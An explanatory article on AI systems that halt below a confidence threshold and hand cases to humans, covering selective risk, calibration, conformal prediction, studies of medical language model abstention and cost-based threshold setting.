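# How AI systems in healthcare and industry stop below a confidence threshold and hand over responsibility

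## What it means for an AI system to stop and hand over

Some AI systems estimate the probability that each answer is right and release the answer only when that estimate reaches a threshold that people set in advance. Below the threshold, the system stops and passes the case to a qualified person. Engineers have built or proposed such systems for reading medical images, transcribing handwritten forms, inspecting manufactured parts and driving cars. Researchers' names for this approach include the reject option, selective classification and deferral.

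In a hypothetical hospital, software checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. At 14:02 it produces a provisional reading of "no collapse" with a confidence score of 0.81. The hospital's threshold, the lowest score at which the software may report by itself, is 0.95. Because the score is too low, the software files no reading and adds the image to the on-duty radiologist's worklist with a note explaining why. She accepts the case at 14:09, reads the image, finds no collapse and signs the report. Under the hospital's rules, she is responsible for that reading.

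The halt, the handoff and the transfer of responsibility were separate events. The halt came at 14:02, when the software compared two numbers and withheld its reading without anyone having to act. The handoff was complete only at 14:09, when a particular person accepted the case. The transfer of responsibility came from the hospital's rules and the radiologist's licence, not from the software.

An AI system can stop without anyone taking over. If no radiologist is available, a scan the system declines to read sits on a list that nobody is watching, and the patient may be worse off than with no software at all if the ward staff take silence to mean a normal scan. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, complain that much of the research on selective classification measures the answers a model gives and leaves out what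 happens to the cases it withholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a driving network that disengages and alerts the driver to take over, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". Unlike an X-ray on a worklist, a car at speed also needs a safe state to settle into if the driver is asleep. Even a driver who is awake may not manage the takeover. Microsoft, in a design pattern for systems too uncertain to act, warns that signals can be unclear, unnoticeable or late, and that users may not know how to take control or what to do once they have it.

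A handoff can also go through without transferring responsibility. Suppose a trainee covers the worklist at a hospital where trainees can read images but only senior radiologists can sign reports. The trainee accepts the case and starts work, but someone else is still responsible for the reading. Or suppose the senior radiologist accepts an image at 15:30 that has waited since 14:02. She can answer for her reading, but it would be odd to hold her responsible for the 88 minutes before she saw the image, or for the hospital's choice of 0.95 as the threshold. Laws differ on how to divide responsibility in such cases.

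The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits hospitals in the United States, defines a hand-off between caregivers as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication". This definition requires acceptance, so putting an image on a list is not enough to hand over a case. It also treats passing on the patient and passing on the responsibility as a single act. That is reasonable between two clinicians, because one is already responsible for the patient and the other can take over that responsibility. Software has no such responsibility to pass on, so when it hands over a case, the hospital has to decide separately who is responsible and from what moment.

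### Coverage and selective risk

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the usual method. A confidence function scores each case from 0 to 1 for how likely the model's prediction is to be correct, and the system gives a prediction only if the score reaches a threshold, τ. Two quantities describe the system's performance. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

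$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of cases with } s_i\ge\tau}{N}$$

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } s_i\ge\tau}{\text{number of cases with } s_i\ge\tau}$$

The denominators differ. Selective risk leaves the halted cases out altogether, and it has no value if the system halts on everything. The version here counts every error as one. Geifman and El-Yaniv write the same ratio for any loss function, so that a missed collapse can weigh more than a false alarm:

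$$R=\frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

f(x) is the model's answer, y is the correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between them, and g(x) is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it stops. The denominator is the coverage.

Ten invented X-rays make the trade visible. Case 7 is the image from 14:02.

| Case | Score | Provisional answer | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
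|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | answers | answers | answers |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | answers | answers | answers |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | answers | answers | answers |
| 4 | 0.96 | right | answers | answers | answers |
| 5 | 0.92 | wrong | answers | answers | halts |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | answers | answers | halts |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | answers | answers | halts |
| 8 | 0.74 | wrong | answers | halts | halts |
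| 9 | 0.66 | right | answers | halts | halts |
| 10 | 0.58 | wrong | answers | halts | halts |
| Coverage | | | 10/10 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Selective risk | | | 3/10 = 30% | 1/7 = 14% | 0/4 = 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, case 5 is a missed halt because the software's answer was wrong but its score met the threshold. At 0.95 the software halts on case 5, but cases 6, 7 and 9 become needless halts, which go to the radiologist although the software had them right. Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate. At 0.90 the software would answer five cases and get one wrong, an error rate of 20%. This is worse than at 0.80 because the higher threshold removes two right answers and leaves the wrong one. With thousands of cases and a score that ranks them well, the curve smooths out.

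*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Fastino Labs that picks one answer from a list of options and gives each option a probability. On a sample of general test questions, 81.5% of all its answers were right. With a threshold of 0.8, the model answered 67.9% of the questions and got 95.0% of those right; with 0.9, it answered 56.0% and got 97.4% right. Selective risk thus fell from 18.5% with no threshold to 2.6% at 0.9, while coverage fell by almost half. The same figures imply that about three in five of the answers withheld at 0.9 would have been right. Even a threshold of 0.95 would miss some necessary halts, since 0.72% of all answers were wrong despite scoring 0.95 or more. The developer calculated these figures itself, using data from an outside leaderboard, and a hospital could not apply them to X-rays. They do illustrate how many needless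 halts a low error rate can require.

A score of 0.95 means "right 95 times in 100" only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches observed accuracy. But Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that for trading coverage against risk, the score only has to rank the cases correctly, with the most likely errors at the bottom.

Selective risk also counts only the model's own errors, so it doesn't measure the safety of the whole arrangement. Konuk and colleagues observe that if an evaluation counts only those errors, the best policy appears to be never to answer. They count every prediction by adding the model's errors to those of the doctors who receive the halted cases. In the table above, the software makes no errors at a threshold of 0.95, but if the radiologist misreads one of the six images she receives, one patient in ten still gets a wrong report.

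### Four things that resemble a halt

A separate check may reject a blurred or badly cropped X-ray before it reaches the model. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this design a separated rejector, a filter that uses only the input and not the model's output. Such a filter can recognise an input unlike anything in the training data, but it is little help with an ambiguous case, where the image is clear but the visible evidence does not settle the question. A threshold on the model's own score can catch ambiguous cases, though how well it does so depends on the quality of the score. Staff need to retake an unreadable image but pass an ambiguous one to a better reader.

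The two problems do overlap when the filter fails. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, tested a reader of handwritten digits at NIST, the American standards institute. In one example, an earlier stage of the system had merged a 5 and a 6 into one image, and the classifier, which had to assign a digit to every image, read it as a 7. After that, only a low confidence score could stop the error. Garris and Wilson add that people cannot read some handwriting either. The person who receives a halted case therefore also needs a way to declare it illegible.

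A fixed rule can exclude a whole class of cases from the system, whatever their confidence scores. If a hospital bars its software from reading X-rays of children, a child's image that would have scored 0.99 still goes to the radiologist, and changing the threshold will not alter that. A hospital that counts the barred images as halts will understate the software's coverage of the cases it is allowed to read, and staff will not be able to use the resulting figure to judge whether 0.95 was a good threshold.

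Human approval of every output is a different arrangement, in which a doctor sees each reading, whether it scored 0.99 or 0.55, and confirms or changes it. The software answers nothing by itself, so coverage in the sense used here is zero. Halts can still be useful in such a scheme. Konuk and colleagues tried one set-up in which a model and a non-expert doctor assessed each patient in parallel, and an expert decided when the two disagreed or when the model abstained. A doctor saw every patient regardless, and the model's halt only brought in the expert as well.

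Deferral is most often confused with an "I don't know" that a model has learned to give. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish the two. In deferral, the application that calls the model applies a threshold after the model has finished, and the application's owner can change that threshold without retraining the model. A learned "I don't know" is one of the model's possible answers, and the model selects it because training rewarded that choice on similar questions. The owner cannot adjust it in the same way. A model can also give "I don't know" a probability of 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95 and leaves the application with an answer that doesn't resolve the question. Allahyar and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by accepting "I don't know" when the model selects it and deferring any other answer that falls below the threshold. The application still has to send both kinds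 of case to a person.

### From character readers to licensed professions

*An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. A machine could recognise a character correctly, mistake it for another, or reject it. The designer could either assign a weight to each outcome or fix the rejection rate and look for the lowest error rate at that level. VisionBib, an annotated bibliography of computer vision, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. The term "selective classification" came later, when *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv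 and Wiener, 2010) adopted it for classification with a reject option and called the trade-off between error and rejection the risk-coverage trade-off.

In a NIST system of the early 1990s, a human transcriber keyed in the characters that the machine rejected. Garris and Wilson noted that every rejection added to the hand-keying the machine was meant to reduce, and that some of the rejected classifications were correct. They also compared a plain threshold with a second neural network that only accepted or rejected the first one's answers. They had expected the second network to perform better than the threshold, but it did not. In 1992, more than twenty-five organisations submitted digit classifications with confidence data to a conference on reading census forms. Geist and Wilkinson (1992) plotted error against rejection from these data in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated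 Handprint Characters*.

Factories gave the word "reject" a second meaning, because production managers use it for defective parts. Haralick, writing about recognition and inspection machines, uses it to mean that the machine is unable to carry out the inspection: "Judgment is reserved." A part rejected in Haralick's sense may be sound, and somebody still has to look at it.

A census bureau can tolerate a misread digit, but in medicine and safety-critical industry a licensed or certified person must be able to answer for certain decisions. This is a further reason for AI systems in those fields to hand over uncertain cases. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, citing work from 2018 and 2021, reports that the US regulator had approved only a handful of machine-learning medical products for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings. Clinicians were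 expected to oversee every use of the rest. The paper proposes selective prediction as a middle ground, in which the software gives guidance on easy cases and a human expert takes the difficult ones.

Stopping below a confidence threshold is attractive because it directs scarce professional time to the cases that seem to need it, and because a qualified person takes responsibility for each halted case once the handoff is complete. When a case is above the threshold, such as an image that scores 0.97, no radiologist looks at it. Whoever allowed the software to report at that score must therefore be ready to answer for the reading, even if it is occasionally wrong.

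## What a confidence score measures and when it misleads

The software in the hypothetical hospital could have calculated its score of 0.81 in several ways, which respond to different causes of error. The X-ray may fit two readings about equally well, the software may have learned from too few similar images, or the image may show something the developers never planned for. A score that falls in one of these situations may stay high in another, so a threshold of 0.95 protects patients only against errors that come with a score below it.

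### How software produces a score

Most image classifiers use a class probability. The software calculates a raw number, z, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the software's raw outputs are 2.00 for "no collapse" and 0.55 for "collapse", they convert to probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19, and the larger one becomes the confidence score. This score drops when the evidence is balanced between the listed answers, so it is useful for ambiguous images. But it cannot show that none of the listed answers applies. If someone sends the software an X-ray of a foot, the two probabilities still add up to one, and either may be 0.99.

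Disagreement among several models can also be used as a confidence score. Developers train copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how widely their answers vary. The copies tend to agree on cases that the training images covered well and differ on cases that were rare in them. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs a single model several times and switches off a random part of it each time. Neither method can detect an error that all the copies or runs share. If the people who labelled the training X-rays regularly overlooked small lung collapses, five copies trained on those labels will probably all overlook them too.

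The X-ray of the foot calls for a score based on distance from the training data. Inside a neural network each image becomes a list of numbers, and the score can fall as that list moves away from the lists for the training images. This works only if the network keeps unlike images apart, which ordinary training does not ensure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, describe a system called TRUECAM that constrains the network so that distances survive the conversion:

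$$L_1\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;L_2\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are two images, h(x) is the network's list of numbers for an image, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from giving an unfamiliar image the same numbers as a familiar one. A final Gaussian process layer then assigns a new image more uncertainty the farther it is from the training images. The network only has to run once per image, and this version was five times as fast as Monte Carlo dropout. Distance helps little, though, when an ordinary-looking X-ray shows a faint line that could be either the edge of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin.

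Language models need other methods because they write their answers as text. A model builds a sentence from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

A confidence score taken from a language model's output probabilities measures the probability of a particular wording, and one diagnosis can have many wordings. Suppose a model gives "no collapse" a probability of 0.45, "no pneumothorax" 0.40 and "collapse" 0.15. Pneumothorax is the medical term for a collapsed lung, so the first two answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.85. A program that uses only the most likely wording will report 0.45 and stop needlessly.

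In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) compared two output formats by training two versions of the same medical image model. One wrote its answer as text, and the other returned a probability for each option on a list. The second version's probabilities matched observed accuracy much better, with an error up to ten times smaller. The two versions answered about equally well on most tasks, though the text version was better at counting blood cells. Tang and Chen acknowledge that the list version also received more training signal per image and had an extra component, so the output format may not explain the whole difference. The test sets were small, with 200 cases for most tasks.

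A developer without access to token probabilities can ask a model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree in meaning. Low agreement is a good reason to halt, but high agreement shows only that the answer is stable, since a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one. The same problem arises when several models discuss a question. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) presents ProbeGuard, a method for medical language models that reach a consensus over several rounds. ProbeGuard decides whether to withhold their answer based on how the consensus formed.

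The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. A reply of "90% sure" is generated like any other text, and nothing in the process ties the number to how often the model is right. Tang and Chen, summarising earlier medical studies, conclude that neither stated confidence nor token probability carries much information about whether an answer is correct. They attribute this partly to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which raises accuracy but also inflates confidence.

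### Ranking and calibration

A confidence threshold needs a score that is lower for outputs more likely to be wrong. For a score of 0.95 to mean a 95% chance of being correct, the score must be calibrated. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts n cases into M bins by score and, in each bin, takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average score. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

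$$\widehat{\text{ECE}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Two invented programs, each right on 75% of X-rays, show how the properties come apart.

| Program | Share of cases | Score | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 50% | 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Inflated | 50% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Constant | 100% | 0.75 | 75% | 0 |

The inflated program has a poor ECE of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.195, but a threshold of 0.95 still cuts its error rate from 25% to 10% because it halts on the less accurate half of its cases. The constant program has a perfect ECE of zero but is useless for deciding when to stop, because any threshold up to 0.75 lets every answer through and any higher threshold halts on everything.

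Inflated confidence scores are much easier to repair than scores that rank cases badly. If a hospital finds that a score of 0.99 goes with 90% accuracy, it can relabel the scores. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. In a classifier with two answers, this changes the probabilities but keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot fix a bad ranking.

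Good ranking on the whole is still not enough to guarantee that a higher threshold means fewer errors. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a preprint from March, works out the exact condition. Let SA(t) be the accuracy of the answers that score at least t, which is one minus the selective risk, and let φ(t) be the coverage. For a lower threshold t₁ and a higher one t₂,

$$SA(t_1)=\frac{\phi(t_2)}{\phi(t_1)}\,SA(t_2)+\frac{\phi(t_1)-\phi(t_2)}{\phi(t_1)}\,A(t_1,t_2)$$

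where A(t₁, t₂) is the accuracy of the cases between the two thresholds. Accuracy at the lower threshold is therefore a weighted average of two groups: the cases that a higher threshold would keep and the cases it would drop. Raising the threshold helps only if the dropped cases are less accurate than the kept ones. If they are more accurate, Doku calls the stretch between the thresholds an inversion zone. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, there are no such zones anywhere on the scale.

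The ten X-rays in the earlier table contain an inversion zone between 0.80 and 0.90, which is why the error rate there rose with the threshold.

Doku adds a stronger condition, that a system must always be at least as likely to be right on a case with a higher score as on a case with a lower one. This rules out inversion zones. The inflated program meets this condition, so neither condition requires calibration. Doku concedes that the mathematics is simple and amounts to asking that confidence "means what it should". Developers can check the condition before a system goes live by sorting cases with known answers into bands by score and looking for a higher band with lower accuracy.

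Doku ran this check on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public set of American hospital records. The software assigned each stay to one of twelve care pathways.

| Score band | Hospital stays | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 64.8% |
| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 86.1% |
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 93.9% |

Accuracy rose from each band to the next, and the ECE was only 0.032, so the score ranked cases well and was close to calibrated. Five wide bands are a coarse test, however, because accuracy could dip slightly as confidence rises within a band. A hospital can use a good confidence score to decide which answers to trust, but a weak model may produce very few of them. This software was right on just 34.8% of stays overall. At a threshold of 0.6, it answered 8% of cases with 86.4% accuracy. At 0.95, it was right 98.6% of the time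 but answered fewer than 1% of cases.

### How an average can hide a group

Calibration is an average over patients, so a calibrated score can still be too high for some groups. Suppose 1,000 patients all receive a score of 0.95. The software reads 97% of the images correctly for the 900 patients in group A, but only 77% for the 100 patients in group B. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches the score.

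$$\frac{900\times0.97+100\times0.77}{1000}=\frac{873+77}{1000}=0.95$$

The score is exactly calibrated, so the ECE for these patients is zero. But the error rate is 3% in group A and 23% in group B, which has a tenth of the patients and 23 of the 50 errors. Group B might be patients whose images come from an older scanner, or people with a second lung disease that was rare in the training data. Moving the threshold does not help, because both groups have the same score. The hospital would have to calculate accuracy separately for group B, which it can do only if it has recorded which patients are in that group.

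An evaluator who looks for such a gap can still miss it if the records group patients too crudely. Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of their lung cancer system across racial groups in TCGA, a public collection of slides. The difference between the best and worst groups was 38.1% smaller than with an ordinary classifier. But the three groups were White (678 patients), "Not reported" (165) and "Others" (98), and a high error rate in one community within "Others" could easily go unnoticed.

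Patients can also be grouped by whether they have the disease, and this may be the division that matters most for diagnosis. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive care patients from clinical measurements and chest X-rays. They calculated the ECE for all patients, then separately for those with and without each condition. For the MedFuse model, the average ECE over the 25 conditions was 2.08 percentage points for all patients, 8.86 for those without the condition and 49.20 for those with it. For one group of respiratory diseases, the ECE was 0.68 points for all patients but 92.06 for those who had such a disease.

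Lechuga López and colleagues interpret these figures as severe overconfidence, but splitting patients by their true diagnosis can produce large gaps even when a score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a disease affects 6% of patients and a program always answers "absent" with a score of 0.94. It is right for 94% of patients, so its ECE is zero. Yet it is wrong for every patient with the disease, which gives a gap of 94 points in that group and 6 points among the rest. These gaps are close to those for the respiratory diseases (92.06 and 5.53), so the results may mostly show that the model could not detect rare conditions. Under either interpretation, the consequence for patients is the same, because a threshold of 0.90 would release all those "absent" answers and nobody would look at the patients who were ill.

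The study also measured how the models performed as they withheld their least certain predictions. One measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. MedFuse scored 0.739 when it answered for everyone. Its summary score across the range of thresholds was lower, at 0.705, though abstention should have raised it. Some of the drop comes from very strict thresholds, where the model answers for hardly any patients with the condition and the AUROC becomes unstable. Conditions with a larger error among affected patients tended to do worse under abstention, and two other model designs showed the same pattern.

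Temperature scaling left the figure at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, although the gains for individual conditions were seldom statistically significant. The same change worsened the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.08 to 4.88, so a developer choosing between the two models by overall ECE would have picked the one that was worse at abstaining. These results come from one set of intensive care records.

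### Cases unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and the cases developers used to train or test it. A new scanner or a change in the local population can cause it. Scores often stay high under shift because a classifier extends the patterns it learned to inputs outside the range of its training data. Suppose that a brighter patch at the edge of the lung made "collapse" slightly more likely in the training images, and the software learned to add a fixed amount to the raw number for "collapse" with each step in brightness. If a faulty scanner then produces images three times as bright as any in training, the software keeps adding at the same rate. The raw number for "collapse" far exceeds the other, and softmax turns the difference into a score of 0.99, even though any radiologist would reject the image.

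Zhang and colleagues designed TRUECAM to address this problem and published their tests in June 2026. The system distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on digitised microscope slides. It cuts each slide into small tiles and discards those that do little to distinguish the two cancers, such as tiles of inflamed or dead tissue. It also scores how unfamiliar each slide looks and holds back slides that exceed a limit, so the classifier never assigns them a cancer type.

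TRUECAM then uses a method called conformal prediction to decide whether to abstain. The developers take 100 patients with confirmed diagnoses and check how low the classifier's probability for the correct cancer type sometimes falls. They use this to set a cut-off that the correct type will exceed in, say, 95% of patients. For each new patient, the system lists every type with a probability above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.30, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 put one type on the list, and the system reports it. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 put both types on the list, so the system refers the patient to a pathologist.

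To test the filter, the researchers mixed cancer slides with an equal number of slides showing normal tissue from beside a tumour. A laboratory could submit such a slide by mistake, and neither cancer type would be a correct answer for it. The target was for 95% of lists to contain the right answer. Without the filter only 47.7% did, about as expected when half the slides have no right answer. A filter strict enough to stop 98% of the normal slides raised the figure to 93.1%, but it also stopped 13.1% of the cancer slides. A further step, which makes the system abstain more often to compensate for unsuitable slides that the filter misses, brought the result close to 95% for every mixture tested.

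These results came from Inception-v3, an older image classifier. UNI and CONCH, two larger models that other researchers had trained on many kinds of tissue slide, separated normal from cancerous slides better, and their filters stopped only about 5% of the cancer slides. A foreignness score based on class probabilities worked better with Inception-v3, while one based on distance worked better with the larger models. A laboratory that replaces its model would therefore have to choose and test the filter again.

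On cancer slides alone, TRUECAM met its error targets. With Inception-v3 and a 5% target, the number of wrong answers among 89 test patients fell from 14 to fewer than 4, and the system abstained on about 15. But a list with both cancer types counts as a success because it always contains the right one, so the error rate among patients who received a definite answer, called the selective risk, can be higher than the target. In one test with a 1% target, it was 1.9%. The system also met its targets on slides from a separate collection, CPTAC, after the researchers reset the cut-off using 100 patients from that collection. A new hospital would presumably need its own confirmed cases to reset the cut-off.

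An error target can also cause needless abstention. TITAN, one of the larger models, already had an error rate below 5% on the CPTAC slides. When the researchers set a 5% target, the method still withheld answers for some patients by returning empty lists.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on only one kind of foreign slide, and they warn that a limit chosen in testing may not work as well on whatever arrives in practice. They have not yet tested the system with pathologists receiving the cases it halts. An earlier study of lung cancer slides, *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022), reported more encouraging results on unfamiliar data. Its threshold still separated reliable from unreliable predictions on slides from other institutions, and even on cancers that had started in a different organ.

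Change over time can be harder to detect, because each new case may look ordinary. Doku trained a program on earlier film ratings from a public dataset and had it predict later ones, with a confidence score based on how many ratings the viewer and the film already had. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% increased it to 1.035, which was worse than withholding nothing. Predictions for viewers with long histories received high scores even when those viewers' tastes had changed. Resetting the threshold on recent data did not help, because the shift had disturbed the ranking of predictions by confidence, and a new cut-off does not change that ranking. Measuring confidence by the disagreement among five models worked better, and withholding a quarter of predictions then reduced the error from 1.024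 to 1.001.

This evidence comes from a single dataset of film ratings, which differ greatly from medical data, but the same mechanism could easily occur in a hospital. A score that reflects how many similar cases the software has seen would stay high for a common type of scan after the hospital changed its treatment guidelines, even if the old cases no longer predicted the right decision.

### Whether medical language models abstain

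In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models decline medical questions they cannot safely answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on American licensing exams, and from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. Each question appeared in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without some key details, and one with both changes. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose which details to remove. For example, a question about chest pain might lose the heart tracing result, leaving several diagnoses possible.

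The researchers also had human annotators check a sample of the altered questions. The annotators judged abstention medically appropriate in 77.55% of cases, but the model abstained on only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed with it 71.43% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would have abstained on seven, five of them correctly. If the sample was that small, the exact rates are uncertain, but five out of 38 is still very low. A clinic that brought in a doctor only when the model abstained would have missed most of the questions that needed one.

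Machcha and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the length of the list of answers it needed to include the right one 90% of the time, the same kind of list that TRUECAM uses. The lists usually grew when the model had the option to abstain, and grew much less when key facts were missing. Some of the growth from the abstain option may be mechanical, since it gives the list one more item to include. The weak effect of missing facts is more worrying, because missing facts should make a model less certain.

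Common ways of improving a model's answers, including worked examples in the prompt, instructions to reason step by step and larger models, did not consistently increase abstention. Qwen models with built-in reasoning switched on were slightly more accurate and abstained slightly less often. Machcha and colleagues note that this agrees with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests on mixed subjects whose subtitle is "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". Training that rewards a model for reaching an answer may make it less likely to decline, although the medical tests do not establish the cause.

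Across the tests, models with longer lists tended to be less accurate, and the researchers suggest using list length as a signal to halt. A threshold would work only if a single model's lists were longer on the questions it gets wrong, and comparing models and test conditions does not show this. The method also requires token probabilities, which OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models, so the study had to leave those models out.

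Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs (almost) never abstain under medical uncertainty*. Tang and Chen cite that paper and the work of Machcha and colleagues as evidence that a model's tendency to abstain is almost unrelated to its accuracy. If so, a hospital cannot infer from a high exam score that a model will stop when it should, and has to test accuracy and abstention separately. Machcha and colleagues caution that their results, which include models such as GPT-4.1 from 2025, may not hold for newer ones. Their questions also came with a fixed list of answers that included abstaining. A patient's question has no such list, and a model that fails to choose "abstain" from a list may be even less likely to abstain without being given the option.

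## How the threshold is set and tested

The hypothetical hospital can set its threshold of 0.95 with a short calculation that weighs the harm of a wrong reading against the cost of having a radiologist look. Testing the threshold is harder. The hospital needs hundreds or thousands of cases with known answers to show that the software makes few enough errors above 0.95, and it has to keep checking for as long as the software is in use.

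### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a wrong reading costs E on average, a review costs R, and the radiologist misreads a share h of the cases she receives. If the software's answer has a probability p of being right, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Handing the case over costs R plus hE, because a radiologist's error does as much harm as the software's. The software should halt when releasing the answer would cost more:

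$$(1-p)E>R+hE\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p<1-h-\frac{R}{E}$$

With E = 1,000, R = 20 and h = 0.03, the threshold is 1 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.95. The units of R and E don't matter, since the rule uses only their ratio. The X-ray from 14:02 scored 0.81, so releasing its reading would have had an expected loss of 190, compared with 50 for a handoff. For an image that scores 0.97, the expected loss is 30 for releasing the reading and still 50 for a handoff.

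If the radiologist never erred, the threshold would rise to 0.98. She would then receive more cases, because a handoff is more useful when the recipient is more likely to be right. If she misread 10% of the cases she received, the threshold would fall to 0.88. In the rule, h is her error rate on halted cases, which are often harder than her usual work. A hospital that uses her routine error rate instead will probably set the threshold too high.

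Nobody knows the exact cost of a missed lung collapse, but the threshold changes fairly little with E. Doubling E to 2,000 raises the threshold only from 0.95 to 0.96, and at 10,000 it is 0.968. It can never pass 0.97, however large E is, because above that point the software is more reliable than the radiologist. The rule is more sensitive to errors in the score, which has to be calibrated because the rule uses it as the probability p. If a score ranks cases well but is badly calibrated, the hospital can instead try a range of thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

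Exam scoring leads to the same rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a language model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays only when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

To see the link with the cost rule, call the penalty L and compare each result with a right answer. Abstaining gives up 1 point, so R = 1. A wrong answer gives up 1 + L points, so E = 1 + L. Abstaining carries no risk of a further error, so h = 0, and the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + L), or L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, 9 gives 0.90 and 19 gives 0.95. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

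Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, which puts the threshold at zero and makes a guess always worth trying. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores favor those that guess, which may help explain why medical language models abstain so rarely.

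Stating the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make a model abstain when it should. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of 2025 and explained the scoring with each question. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but still too rarely. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. Having GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30 with a penalty of 1. A clinic therefore cannot enforce a threshold of 0.90 by writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a model's instructions. It needs separate software that compares a tested score with the threshold and withholds the answer if the score is too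 low.

### Separate thresholds for missed disease and false alarms

The rule so far weights every error equally, but a missed collapse can kill a patient, while a false alarm may mean only a second scan. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) weights the two errors differently and accounts for the human reviewer making either one. In its tests, a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

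Using that ratio, let a missed collapse cost 1,000 and a false alarm 100, and let q be the probability that the patient has a collapse. The software has three options:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Report "no collapse" | 1,000q |
| Report "collapse" | 100(1 − q) |
| Hand over | 20 + 0.03 × [1,000q + 100(1 − q)] |

Reporting "no collapse" has the lowest expected loss when q is below 0.024, and reporting "collapse" has the lowest when q is above 0.61. Cases in between should go to the radiologist. The software therefore needs to be 97.6% confident to report no collapse but only 61% confident to report one.

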